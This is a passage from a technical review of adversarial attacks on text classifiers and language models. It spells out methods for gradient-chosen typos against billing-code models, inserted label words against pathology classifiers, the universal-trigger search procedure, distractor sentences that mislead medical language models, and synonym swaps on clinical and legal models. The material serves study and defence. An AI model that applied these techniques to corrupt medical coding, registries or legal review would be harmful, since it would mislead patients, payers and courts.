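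The summaries contained 8,921 different codes, but Raja and Tuwani kept only the 50 most frequent. They argued that rare codes would be too easy to attack, because a model may rely on a few keywords for each one, which an attacker could add or remove. That left 8,067 summaries for training and 1,730 for testing. To measure performance, they took the five codes that the model scored highest for each summary and calculated what share of them the human coders had also assigned. This top-5 precision was 0.62 on the unaltered summaries.

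The model was a convolutional network, which slides a set of pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. Each filter looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. If $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$, a filter with weights $u$ and window length $m$ computes

$$h_i = g\big(u \cdot [e_i; e_{i+1}; \dots; e_{i+m-1}] + b\big), \qquad v = \max_i h_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $g$ a fixed function. The model keeps only $v$, the strongest response anywhere in the document. If "tracheostomy tube" produces the strongest response for some filter, misspelling it makes $v$ drop to the next-best match. If the same phrase appears again further down, $v$ may hardly change, so the attacker has to misspell that one too.

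The attack follows the loop from the previous section. In each round it computes the gradient for every word, picks the word with the largest gradient and generates all its possible typos by inserting a letter, deleting one, swapping two or replacing one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. It keeps the typo that gives the lowest top-5 precision and moves on to a different word. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani ran the same program with words picked at random.

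| Typos per summary | Top-5 precision, random words | Top-5 precision, words chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.574 | 0.462 |
| 30 | 0.567 | 0.377 |

The summaries averaged about 1,400 tokens, so 30 typos affected roughly 2 percent of the tokens in each. These typos reduced the number of correct codes in the top five from about three to fewer than two. A run over the whole test set took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card, or 17 to 33 seconds per summary.

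In one summary, ten typos reduced the precision from 0.8 to 0.2. The attack misspelled both mentions of "tracheostomy" in the paper's excerpts as "tacheostomy", and "pneumothorax" as "pneumothroax". The codes for ventilation and for catheters in a vein and an artery dropped out of the model's top five, and codes for anaemia and fluid around the lung entered it. For another patient, who had undergone heart bypass surgery, all five of the model's codes were correct before the attack. After 20 typos, only one was correct, and the code for the bypass was no longer among the five.

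On a few summaries, the attack raised the precision instead of lowering it, from 0.2 to 0.8 in one case and from 0.4 to 1.0 in another. This happened because the program always keeps its best typo for the chosen word, even when every option raises the precision. Raja and Tuwani ran out of time to fix this, and they expect a corrected version to lower the average further.

### Tolerance of noise and resistance to attack

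The random typos did little harm, and Raja and Tuwani conclude that the model is somewhat robust to ordinary misspellings. The same model lost 39 percent of its precision when the attack chose which words to misspell. The two results are compatible because, if $q(x')$ is the precision on an altered summary $x'$ with $K$ typos, a noise test estimates the average of $q(x')$ over random typos, while an attack searches for the lowest value that any $K$ typos can produce.

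In a long document, random and chosen typos can do very different amounts of damage. If 30 of 1,400 words determined the codes, 30 random typos would hit fewer than one of them on average, and would miss them all about half the time. An attacker who knew which words they were could hit all 30. This example is invented and simplified, but the table shows a similar pattern. The second and third sets of ten chosen typos each reduced precision slightly more than the first, while the damage from random typos levelled off. At 30 typos, the chosen ones had done more than four times as much damage as the random ones.

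If anything, the random column overstates the harm from natural errors, because the program picked words at random but then tried every typo for each word and kept the most damaging one. The gradient column may understate what an attacker can do, because a greedy search may not find the most damaging set of 30 typos.

If random typos barely reduce a classifier's performance on a test set, that is useful evidence that it can handle doctors' hasty typing and bad scans, but very weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026) added random typos to abstracts of COVID-19 papers, which a logistic regression sorted into three topics. A nine-letter word, for example, had a 5 percent chance of an error. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.773 to 0.765. Even a simple model based on whole words can tolerate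 a good deal of random noise, because an abstract usually has other words that indicate the same topic.

### How far the coding result reaches

Raja and Tuwani's attacker must compute the gradient from the model's internals, which an outside billing office would not have. This may matter less if the model returns scores, because deletion ranking worked about as well as gradients, or better, in most of the comparisons by Yoo and colleagues. Ranking the words of an average summary this way would take roughly 1,400 queries. Coding software might save an attacker some of that work. Chang and colleagues note that such systems need to explain their codes and that attackers could exploit the explanations too. For instance, a tool that highlights the words behind each code nearly gives the attacker a list of words to misspell.

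The experiment also covers only one model, of a type that was already old in 2020, and only the top 50 codes out of thousands. The argument that rare codes are easier to attack is plausible, but Raja and Tuwani did not test it.

The attack was also untargeted, so it pushed correct codes out of the top five without trying to add one that pays more. A typo can hide the evidence for a diagnosis, but it is less obvious how it could create evidence for another. The new codes in the published examples include a heart ultrasound, a blood transfusion and an old heart attack, and there is no sign that they would pay more than the codes they replaced.

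The typos also probably wouldn't always pass for haste. Thirty in 1,400 words is well below the error rate in the Swedish notes, but the attack doesn't spread them evenly. In the bypass patient's summary, one short run of diagnoses became "cbg, x4, hyperlipiddemia, axiety, hypertnesion, migranes, gi, bleedd". Six of those eight words contain a typo, and a human coder would probably notice. The first typo could also mislead a reader. "CABG" stands for coronary artery bypass grafting, but "CBG" is a common abbreviation for capillary blood glucose, so "cbg x4" could be taken for four blood sugar readings. The rest of the note would clear this up, but a typo in an abbreviation can change its meaning, which a typo in a long word rarely does. The paper reports no test of whether human coders noticed the typos or would still have assigned the same codes.

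### Models that use word pieces

Raja and Tuwani expected models with word pieces to fail as well, because those models learn their pieces from correctly spelled text. Hassan and colleagues, by contrast, think that word pieces and training on noisy text together let BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, handle mild errors. Their evidence is thin. They gave BioBERT 103 abstracts, with and without spelling correction, and found no clear difference, which may only mean that the abstracts contained few errors. Neither paper tested deliberately chosen typos on a model that uses word pieces.

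In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) put one typo into every medical term in a text, either by swapping two letters or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. An attacker could do this with a medical dictionary and no access to the model. They tested two versions of BERT that marked every disease or chemical in the text, one trained on abstracts of biomedical papers and the other also on MIMIC-III notes.

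Swapped letters lowered the F1 score for diseases from about 0.83 to between 0.44 and 0.47, and neighbouring-key typos lowered it to about 0.36. Most of the loss came from diseases the models failed to mark. For the version trained on clinical notes, neighbouring-key typos reduced recall from 0.83 to 0.27. Scores for chemicals fell less, from about 0.90 to between 0.58 and 0.73. The extra training on real notes, which contain typos, brought no consistent benefit. In a separate task, where the models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, typos in one sentence lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.83 to between 0.62 and 0.77.

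So word pieces do not make a model immune to typos. But typos do more damage in these tasks than in document classification, because a model that marks diseases has to find each misspelled name separately, while a coding model can miss one mention of a disease and pick up the next. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, also found large losses on short texts, where there is little other text to make up for a damaged word. They gave ClinicalBERT, another version trained on hospital notes, pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Deleting at most one random letter per pair lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 76.8 percent, and replacing a word with a common misspelling lowered it to 73.9 percent.

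Tests on newer models look more reassuring, but they cover only noise. Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, used Phi-4, a medium-sized language model, to extract findings from colonoscopy and pathology reports. They added one to five typos per report and made sure that each noisy test set included misspellings of key terms such as "adenoma" and "dysplasia". F1 scores fell only modestly, with diagnoses staying stable and polyp sizes affected most. Like Araujo and colleagues, they chose the terms for their medical meaning, not for their effect on the model.

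As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of deliberately chosen typos on an ICD coding system from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (Koo, 2025), which found that random scanning errors in discharge summaries barely affected how well two large language models predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and found that realistic keyboard errors reduced performance in every model family they came from. Chosen typos would probably hurt a current coding system more than random ones, as they did in the experiments by Raja and Tuwani and by Gao and colleagues, but how much more is unknown.

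## Inserted words

Unlike most misspellings, an inserted word can create evidence for a wrong label. The attacker leaves the original text unchanged and adds a word that the classifier associates with the wrong label, so that this new evidence outweighs the evidence for the correct one.

The invented email about the JVT in the first section had a raw score of 0.5 and a 0.62 probability of being relevant. "Unsubscribe" had a weight of −0.5. An attacker can leave "JVT" correctly spelled and add two more copies of "unsubscribe" at the bottom of the email. If the model counts repeated words, this lowers the raw score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the model no longer marks the email as relevant.

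A neural network can also learn to rely on a few words, because training reinforces anything that separates the labels in the examples. If nearly every breast cancer report contains "breast" and few other reports do, the word alone is a good predictor. An attacker can guess such words from the list of labels, without querying the model or seeing its weights.

### "Breast" at the end of a pathology report

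Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, tested this guess on 6,360 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US cancer research programme. Each report had one of 25 labels for the site of the cancer. They trained a convolutional network on 80 percent of the reports and attacked it on the other 1,272. The network's filters were three, four and five words wide, and like the billing-code model in the previous section, it kept only each filter's strongest response. The researchers chose this design partly because earlier research had found that it matched or beat BERT on clinical documents where very few words determine the label. A few added words should also do the most harm in such documents.

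The attack added a label name to every test report, either "breast" (a common label), "sarcoma" (moderately common) or "lymphoma" (rare). The table shows the micro F1 score, which for single-label documents is the share labelled correctly. The score was 0.9623 before the attack.

| Word and position | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breast", end | 0.8003 | 0.2335 | 0.1486 | – | 0.1486 |
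| "breast", beginning | 0.9198 | 0.2461 | 0.1682 | – | 0.1682 |
| "breast", random | 0.8066 | 0.7193 | – | 0.5660 | 0.4049 |
| "sarcoma", end | 0.9520 | 0.7594 | 0.6156 | – | 0.6156 |
| "sarcoma", beginning | 0.9615 | 0.7429 | 0.6211 | – | 0.6211 |
| "sarcoma", random | 0.4049 (probably an error) | 0.9261 | – | 0.8585 | 0.7720 |
| "lymphoma", end | 0.9520 | 0.7932 | 0.6824 | – | 0.6824 |
| "lymphoma", beginning | 0.9638 | 0.7862 | 0.6863 | – | 0.6863 |
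| "lymphoma", random | 0.9520 | 0.9465 | – | 0.9033 | 0.8381 |

The model classified 1,224 reports correctly before the attack, 1,018 with one "breast" added at the end, 297 with three and 189 with five. It had labelled 134 reports as breast cancer before the attack, so a model that gave every report that label would score about 0.11. Adding the word five times brought the model's score close to that. Its accuracy on the breast cancer reports was 100 percent under the attack, as expected if the added word was pulling every report towards that label.

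### Why neighbouring copies do more damage

Inserting three copies of "breast" in a row harmed the classifier's performance more than scattering 20 through the report. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that the words have more effect when they are adjacent. The network's design may explain this. A filter three words wide responds most strongly to "breast" when all three words in its window are "breast", but scattered copies are seldom adjacent, so a window usually contains only one. Adding more scattered copies still helps the attack, since each may land beside words that happen to strengthen the response.

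The filter widths also explain why the scores stop falling at five copies. Five copies in a row fill even the widest filter. A sixth only repeats windows already in the document, so the strongest response stays the same.

Adding words at the end also leaves nearly all the original windows intact. The phrases that pointed to lung cancer still produce the same responses, but the responses to "breast" are now larger. By contrast, the typo attack on billing codes required the attacker to find and damage each mention of a diagnosis.

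Inserting the word "breast" once did much less harm at the beginning of a report than at the end or in a random place. The paper does not explain this, but one possible reason is that the first word of a text can only occupy the first slot of a filter, while a word further along passes through every slot. A word at the end would also pass through every slot if the blank padding in short reports comes after the text.

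### Common labels, rare labels and a doubtful number

"Breast" was far more damaging than the other two words. Fatehi and colleagues attribute this to the uneven training data, which biases the network towards common labels. This is plausible, but three words are too few to separate the effect of class size from that of other differences, such as how often each word appears in reports on other cancers. For labels with two-part names, such as "bile duct", they found that one part had no effect and the other behaved like a single-word label. The part that had an effect tended to be the one that occurred more often in the reports. "Lymphoma", for instance, occurred 90 times and "leukemia" only three times.

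The number of reports that changed label follows the same order. When the words were placed at random, the number of reports that the model labelled as breast cancer rose from 134 to 359 with one insertion, 671 with ten and 878 with 20. For "sarcoma" the count rose from 31 to 61, 196 and 312, and for "lymphoma" from 6 to 22, 90 and 179.

The table's score of 0.4049 for one randomly placed "sarcoma" was almost certainly copied from the wrong row. The paper's entry for 20 random copies of "breast" has the same micro F1 and the same macro F1 (the average over the 25 labels), 0.3992. The score is also implausible given the counts above. If it were correct, a single word would have caused 709 additional errors, yet only 30 more reports would have received the sarcoma label. Adding two more copies would then have repaired most of the damage, because three copies gave 0.9261. The true score probably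 lies between 0.9261 and the unattacked 0.9623.

### Misspelling the label names, and replacing them

Fatehi and colleagues also misspelled label names that were already in the reports. They swapped neighbouring letters, deleted one letter, shuffled all the letters, or shuffled all but the first and last. All four methods gave the same micro F1, 0.9230, as one would expect if every misspelling became the same unknown token.

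The misspellings reduced the number of correctly classified reports by only 50, while adding three copies of "breast" at the end reduced it by 927. So the network could usually find the right label from other words, but wrong label names misled it. The researchers propose filtering out all the label names as a defence, and a version trained this way still scored 0.9544 on unaltered reports. The comparison between misspelling and insertion is a little uncertain because the paper's description of the misspelling test lists only "breast", "sarcoma" and "leukemia/lymphoma", while its discussion refers to class names in general. If the test covered only those three, misspelling all 25 might cause more errors.

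Replacing all 25 label names with "breast" wherever they occurred lowered the score to 0.3774. The same replacement with "sarcoma" gave 0.7987 and with "lymphoma" 0.8373. This edit removes evidence for the right label and adds evidence for a wrong one, so it is hardly a fair attack. If "breast" replaces "lung" throughout a report on a lung tumour, a pathologist might well decide that the report now describes breast cancer or makes no sense. The words added at the end are a better test because they aren't a statement about where the tumour is.

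### Who would notice

Fatehi and colleagues argue that insertions are easy to hide in pathology reports because the reports are long, ungrammatical and full of typos and abbreviations, and often run several fields together without clear boundaries. The argument may hold for a single word inserted at a random place, which lowered the model's performance by 16 percentage points. It is much less convincing for "breast breast breast" at the end of a report, which anyone who read that far would see. The paper reports no test with human readers.

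In some pipelines, no person reads the document. In the United States, cancer registries collect pathology reports to track how common each cancer is. *Path-BigBird*, a paper from about 2023 on classifying these reports, describes a neural network in production that automatically extracts information from about 25 percent of all records in the national registry programme. Slides from the National Cancer Institute give a range of 23 to 27 percent, with an accuracy above 98 percent. According to the institute's *NCI-DOE Tools*, if the model does not code a report automatically, staff can use its top two predictions when they screen the report by hand.

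Which reports are coded automatically depends on the model's confidence. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI uses, describes the output as a predicted class with a confidence score that can be used to tune accuracy. An inserted word would therefore do the most harm if it made the model confident of the wrong label, because the report might then be coded without anyone looking at it. Fatehi and colleagues do not report confidence scores, and the registry network is of a different type from theirs, so their figures are weak evidence of how it would respond.

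Misleading organ names can also appear in a report without an attack. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* explains that many reports describe specimens from several organs, but human annotators give the whole report one label. Much of the text may therefore concern organs other than the one in the label. For example, a lung cancer report might mention an earlier breast biopsy three times, and a model that relies too heavily on organ names could misclassify it.

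### Short strings that work on any document

The "breast" attack used the same words on every report. Researchers call a string of this kind a universal trigger. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed how to search for one instead of guessing. If $t$ is the trigger, $x$ a document and $\tilde{y}$ the label the attacker wants, the search looks for

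$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big],$$

where $f(t;x)$ is the model's output for the document with the trigger in front of it, and $L$ is the loss, which is small when the model favours $\tilde{y}$. The average runs over many documents, so a string that only works on one of them scores badly.

The search needs the model's internals and works like this:

1. Choose a length, say three words, and start with "the the the".
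2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of documents that have some other label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
4. For each position, find the words in the vocabulary that should lower the loss most, keep the best combinations, and repeat with a new batch until the trigger stops improving.

Step 4 uses the HotFlip estimate to lower the loss for the wrong label instead of raising it for the right one. For a trigger word with vector $e_i$, the search picks the replacement vector $e'$ that minimises $(e' - e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$. The attacker does the heavy computation only once, and anyone can then paste the trigger into a document without access to the model. Triggers often work on other models too.

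For short film reviews, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews reduced a model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, from 46 percent with one word to 13 percent with ten, but they are easier to spot. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial way to fool the model.

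### Finding telling words by counting

Some triggers can be explained by simple word counts. In a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, adding "nobody" to the second sentence made a model label 99.43 percent of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word with the strongest statistical tie to the contradiction label in the data. Wallace and colleagues measured this tie with pointwise mutual information,

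$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y) = \log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)},$$

which compares how often word $w$ and label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pathology reports are about breast cancer, and that "mastectomy" appears in 80 reports, 76 of them about breast cancer. The word and the label then occur together in 7.6 percent of reports, against 0.8 percent by chance. The ratio is 9.5 and its natural logarithm about 2.25. (These numbers are invented.)

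An attacker with a similar collection of labelled documents could calculate these word scores without using the target model. Adding one of three high-scoring words, "no", "tv" or "naked", cut a model's accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 89 percent to less than 4 percent. A hospital's or law firm's old documents and their labels may therefore be enough to find effective words.

How well this works depends on the model. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, compared convolutional networks, recurrent networks, and networks with self-attention, the mechanism in BERT that relates each token to all the others. The table shows how often a three-word trigger, found with the search by Wallace and colleagues, made the model give a text the attacker's chosen label.

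| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recurrent | 53% | 55% | 30% |
| Self-attention | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Self-attention with GloVe word vectors | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Self-attention with BERT vectors | 16% | 10% | 0% |

The convolutional network, the type that Fatehi and colleagues attacked, was the easiest to fool. When Li and colleagues inserted the words most closely tied to a label in the film reviews, the convolutional model changed its label in 10 to 50 percent of cases, while the self-attention model never did. They conclude that self-attention makes a model less dependent on such words, but the same design failed almost completely on both kinds of review when it used GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors. They also found that an attacker can often build a trigger from a single example by adding random noise to its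 word vectors and averaging the gradients.

### Triggers that read like normal text

Triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" and "breast breast breast" are conspicuous, so later attacks look for ones that read more naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* warns that such triggers can be hard even for people to identify or remove. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept only candidates that fit common patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised strings to which a language model assigned low probability. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The best readable triggers reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 91 percent to as little as 4 percent.

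This small study also shows how much an attacker gains by searching for a trigger instead of guessing one. The guess "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 38 percent, while "sucks lifeless lifeless", which was found by search, lowered it to 9 percent. But unlike Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed words that express an opinion. A reader could reasonably doubt that a glowing review is still positive if it opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage", so many of these successes may not be adversarial examples. Fatehi and colleagues guessed their words, and a search on their model might have found a trigger that names no organ and looks like part of a standard form.

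### One irrelevant sentence in a medical question

A stray medical term can mislead a large language model even when the sentence around it shows that the term has nothing to do with the patient. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, tested this on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where the options act as a short list of labels. To each question they added a sentence containing a term from a wrong answer, used either figuratively or about someone other than the patient. In one case the patient joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. The joke led GPT-4o to choose the single-stranded DNA virus, which was the wrong answer.

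Inserted words lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 percent. General-purpose open models lost about 11 percent on average, and proprietary ones lost just under 4 percent. Extra training on medical text made no significant difference overall. The strongest models tested, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by choosing the added sentences more carefully. A language model wrote eight candidates for each wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that model furthest towards a wrong answer. Nine other open models then lost 19 to 32 percentage points, including models that reason at length before answering. Unlike the pathology experiment, the study also checked whether the added sentences changed the correct answer. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the altered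 questions, and neither thought the correct answer had changed in any of them.

The models appear to use the added term as a clue whether it points to a correct or a wrong option. Four of them averaged about 65 percent on the original questions, 41 percent when the extra sentence pointed to a wrong option, and 78.5 percent when it pointed to the correct one. In one example, the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" changed a model's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. The model's written reasoning labeled the parrot a red herring but still used it as evidence. Hong and colleagues tested only open models, most of them small, so the size of the effect on the best systems of late 2026 is unknown.

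## Replaced words, and whether the document still means the same

Replacing one word with a synonym can both remove evidence for the correct label and add evidence for a wrong one, and the sentence may still read normally. A careful reader can spot typos and stray copies of "breast", but not a good synonym. A bad synonym changes the document's meaning, though, and the model's new label may then be correct. Attack programs try to reject bad synonyms with automatic checks, and much of the dispute about synonym attacks is over how well those checks work.

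### Where the substitutes come from

TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, looks for near-synonyms among word vectors. It compares two words with vectors $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the words have nothing to do with each other. Ordinary word vectors reflect which words keep the same company, so "cheap" and "expensive" end up close together. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, explain, push synonyms together and antonyms apart. It accepts any substitute with a cosine of at least 0.5.

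The BAE attack instead uses BERT, a masked language model. BERT's predictions for a hidden word usually fit the grammar and the topic, but its training doesn't require them to have the same meaning as that word. In "The patient ___ chest pain", both "reports" and "denies" are good predictions.

Neither source covers much medical vocabulary. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) adds vocabularies that do. Its attack first marks the drugs and diseases in a text. It then looks up the drugs in DrugBank, a drug database, and the diseases in MeSH, a list of medical subject terms, and replaces each full name with a listed synonym. A masked model replaces one token at a time, so it could not easily turn "pulmonary eosinophilia" into "Loeffler Syndrome". For every other word, BERT proposes ten candidates. The attack keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and leave the text's sentence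 vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to that of the original text.

If no synonym flips the label, BBAEG tries scrambling two letters of the word or adding symbols at its start or end. As a last resort, it writes out numbers, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

### Drug side effects

Mondal tested BBAEG on models that decide whether a text mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. The texts came from two collections, one of tweets and one of sentences from medical writing. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after the attack.

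| Model | Tweets | Medical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention network (older design) | 0.80 → 0.36 | 0.83 → 0.31 |
| BERT | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.85 → 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 → 0.57 | 0.86 → 0.70 |
| SciBERT | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.50 |
| BioBERT | 0.86 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.45 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.50 |

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on a larger collection of general text, lost 25 points on the tweets and 16 on the medical sentences, while BioBERT lost 49 and 42. The attack also had to change more words to succeed against RoBERTa, about 19 to 23 percent of them, compared with 7 to 13 percent for BioBERT.

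Mondal suggests that models trained on biomedical text are more sensitive to small changes because their training has already covered the vocabulary. That fits the results for BioBERT and SciBERT (the latter trained on scientific papers), but the performance of ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, fell no more than that of plain BERT. Specialist training evidently doesn't protect a model against this attack, though it is less clear whether it makes the model more vulnerable.

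BBAEG lowered accuracy further than TextFooler and BAE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the medical synonyms may not be the main reason. When Mondal tested each kind of edit separately on two of the models, synonyms alone lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points, and scrambled letters alone lowered it by 38. The medical vocabularies mainly help by making the altered text more believable.

In one of her examples, the original sentence describes a successful "challenge" with clozapine, an antipsychotic, in a patient with a history of pulmonary eosinophilia. BAE changed "clozapine" to "hydrochloride" and "eosinophilia" to "disease". Many drugs come as hydrochlorides, so the new sentence no longer identifies a medicine, and a reviewer could fairly say that it no longer reports a drug's side effect. BBAEG instead used "clozapinum", the drug's Latin name, and "Loeffler Syndrome". These replacements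 are much better, but Loeffler syndrome usually means a mild, temporary form of pulmonary eosinophilia. The narrower term doesn't affect whether the sentence mentions a side effect, but it might affect a billing code.

### Court cases

In their attack on court cases, Raj and Devi took substitute words from counter-fitted vectors and fed 1,000 adversarial examples to each of their four models. The figures are percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

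| Model | European Court of Human Rights | US Supreme Court | Supreme Court of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.21 → 33.12 | 68.33 → 36.42 | 67.24 → 22.59 |
| Legal-BERT | 83.42 → 36.27 | 76.47 → 41.67 | 63.37 → 25.26 |
| RoBERTa | 79.27 → 36.05 | 71.69 → 41.91 | 71.26 → 38.92 |
| H-BERT | 81.03 → 39.18 | 78.02 → 43.19 | 74.89 → 37.21 |

Legal-BERT was trained on legislation, contracts and court cases. H-BERT, the chunked model, uses RoBERTa to process each chunk. The other three models take only the end of each case as input.

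The European and Indian tasks each have two labels. In the European task, the model predicts whether the state violated any article of the human rights convention, and in the Indian task, whether the court accepted at least one petition. An accuracy of 23 percent is therefore far worse than guessing, which is possible because the attack searches for the most damaging words in each case separately. The US task has 14 labels for subject areas, such as civil rights or criminal procedure, so a model that fails on it has misclassified the subject of a case rather than its outcome.

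According to Raj and Devi, BERT's performance fell most because it had no legal training, and H-BERT's fell least because it processes the whole text. Their figures only partly support this. On the US cases, BERT lost 32 points, while Legal-BERT and H-BERT each lost 35. RoBERTa lost fewer points than H-BERT on both the US and the Indian cases, although it processes only the end of each text. Since RoBERTa was also the most robust in Mondal's experiments, the choice of base model may matter more than how much of the case the model processes.

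The description of the test also doesn't fully explain what the 1,000 examples were. If all of them had been successful attacks on the model being tested, its accuracy would have been zero, so they presumably include failed attempts or examples made for a different model. The result would mean something different in each case.

### Changes that lawyers suggested

Lawyers can also help choose the edits. For *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked legal experts which changes to the facts of a case could not affect the ruling, or usually would not. The resulting attacks hardly use synonyms. They remove a paragraph number or the dot after it, or they replace one word or punctuation mark with a mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word in BERT's training. Separate versions target articles, auxiliary verbs and prepositions. They exclude prepositions between numbers, as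 well as "of" and "for", because "of" can indicate ownership and "for" can indicate purpose.

In one European case, covering a single square bracket in front of "the first applicant" changed Legal-BERT's prediction from no violation to violations of six provisions, although a lawyer would give the bracket no legal weight.

Such failures were rare, however, if the paper's results table is right. Each type of change altered between 0.17 and 0.34 percent of Legal-BERT's predictions of the European court's rulings, and between 0.19 and 0.47 percent of its predictions of which violations the applicants had alleged. But according to the paper's text, irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40 percent of Legal-BERT's judgments. The larger number may come from an earlier draft, or it may count the cases in which at least one of many possible changes worked. The second explanation is plausible, because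 if a case has 500 words and covering any one of them has a 0.34 percent chance of changing the prediction, the average case contains 1.7 such words. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 14.40 percent figure is not safe to rely on.

Two models built for long texts, Longformer and BigBird, did much worse in the same table. Covering single words changed 18.1 percent of Longformer's predicted rulings and 16.7 percent of BigBird's. All these figures count any changed prediction, including a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

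Chen and colleagues also tested the models on contract clauses, each labelled as one of 100 types. Hiding one word in a clause changed 11.3 percent of Legal-BERT's labels. They admit that it isn't fair to count some of these changes against the model, because a word such as "vegetables" may be the only sign that a clause belongs under "agriculture", and a human who couldn't see that word couldn't label the clause either.

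### Near-synonyms in clinical and legal text

Researchers developed most of these attacks on film reviews, which repeat their verdict in many ways. A clinical or legal text may state the decisive fact only once, and replacing a single word with a similar one can change the consequences. In these invented examples, each substitute fits the grammar and the topic.

| Original | Substitute | A label that changes | A label that stays the same |
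|---|---|---|---|
| Patient **denies** chest pain | **reports** | Billing code for chest pain | Type of document |
| The tenant **may** renew | **shall** | Whether the clause imposes a duty | Type of clause (renewal) |
| Seizure after starting **clozapine** | **olanzapine** | Which drug caused the harm | Whether the sentence reports a side effect |
| The driver was **negligent** | **reckless** | Possibly the ruling | Area of law |

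"Denies" and "reports" have similar word vectors because both come before symptoms in thousands of notes. Counter-fitting separates only the pairs listed as opposites, and a general list may well omit this one, since the two verbs are opposites mainly in medical notes. Clozapine and olanzapine also have similar vectors because both are antipsychotics and occur in similar sentences. All four swaps pass a part-of-speech check.

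The last two columns matter when judging an experiment, because the same swap can preserve the correct label for one task and change it for another. This is less of a concern for Raj and Devi's US results than for their European and Indian ones, because a clumsy synonym rarely turns a criminal procedure case into a tax case but can easily alter a fact on which a ruling depends.

In privilege review, lawyers pick out confidential communications with their clients, which they may withhold, before handing over documents. A classifier trained on emails that still carry the heading "privileged and confidential" can learn to recognise the heading instead of the legal advice, just as a classifier of government documents can learn to rely on a security stamp. Rewording the heading might then flip the model's label, though a lawyer would still make the same decision. Changing "counsel" to "adviser"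 in the body is more likely to change the correct label, because privilege generally protects advice from a lawyer and many advisers aren't lawyers.

### What a similarity threshold lets through

Raj and Devi's safeguard was a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. They discarded an altered case if its cosine with the original was below 0.5. A simple model shows how little this may exclude. Suppose a document has $n$ different words, each with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the document's vector is their sum. If an attacker replaces $k$ words with completely unrelated ones, the two sums still have $n-k$ vectors in common, so

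$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{n-k}{n} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

In an average European case of 1,619 words, a threshold of 0.5 would allow 809 unrelated replacements, and a threshold of 0.98 would still allow 32. Replacing one decisive word lowers the cosine by 0.0006. Real encoders are more sophisticated and might be more sensitive to some words, but any score for a long document tends to change little when a single "not" is lost. Comparing only the affected sentence is stricter. In a 20-word sentence, one unrelated replacement would lower the cosine to 0.95, which fails a threshold of 0.98 but passes one of 0.5.

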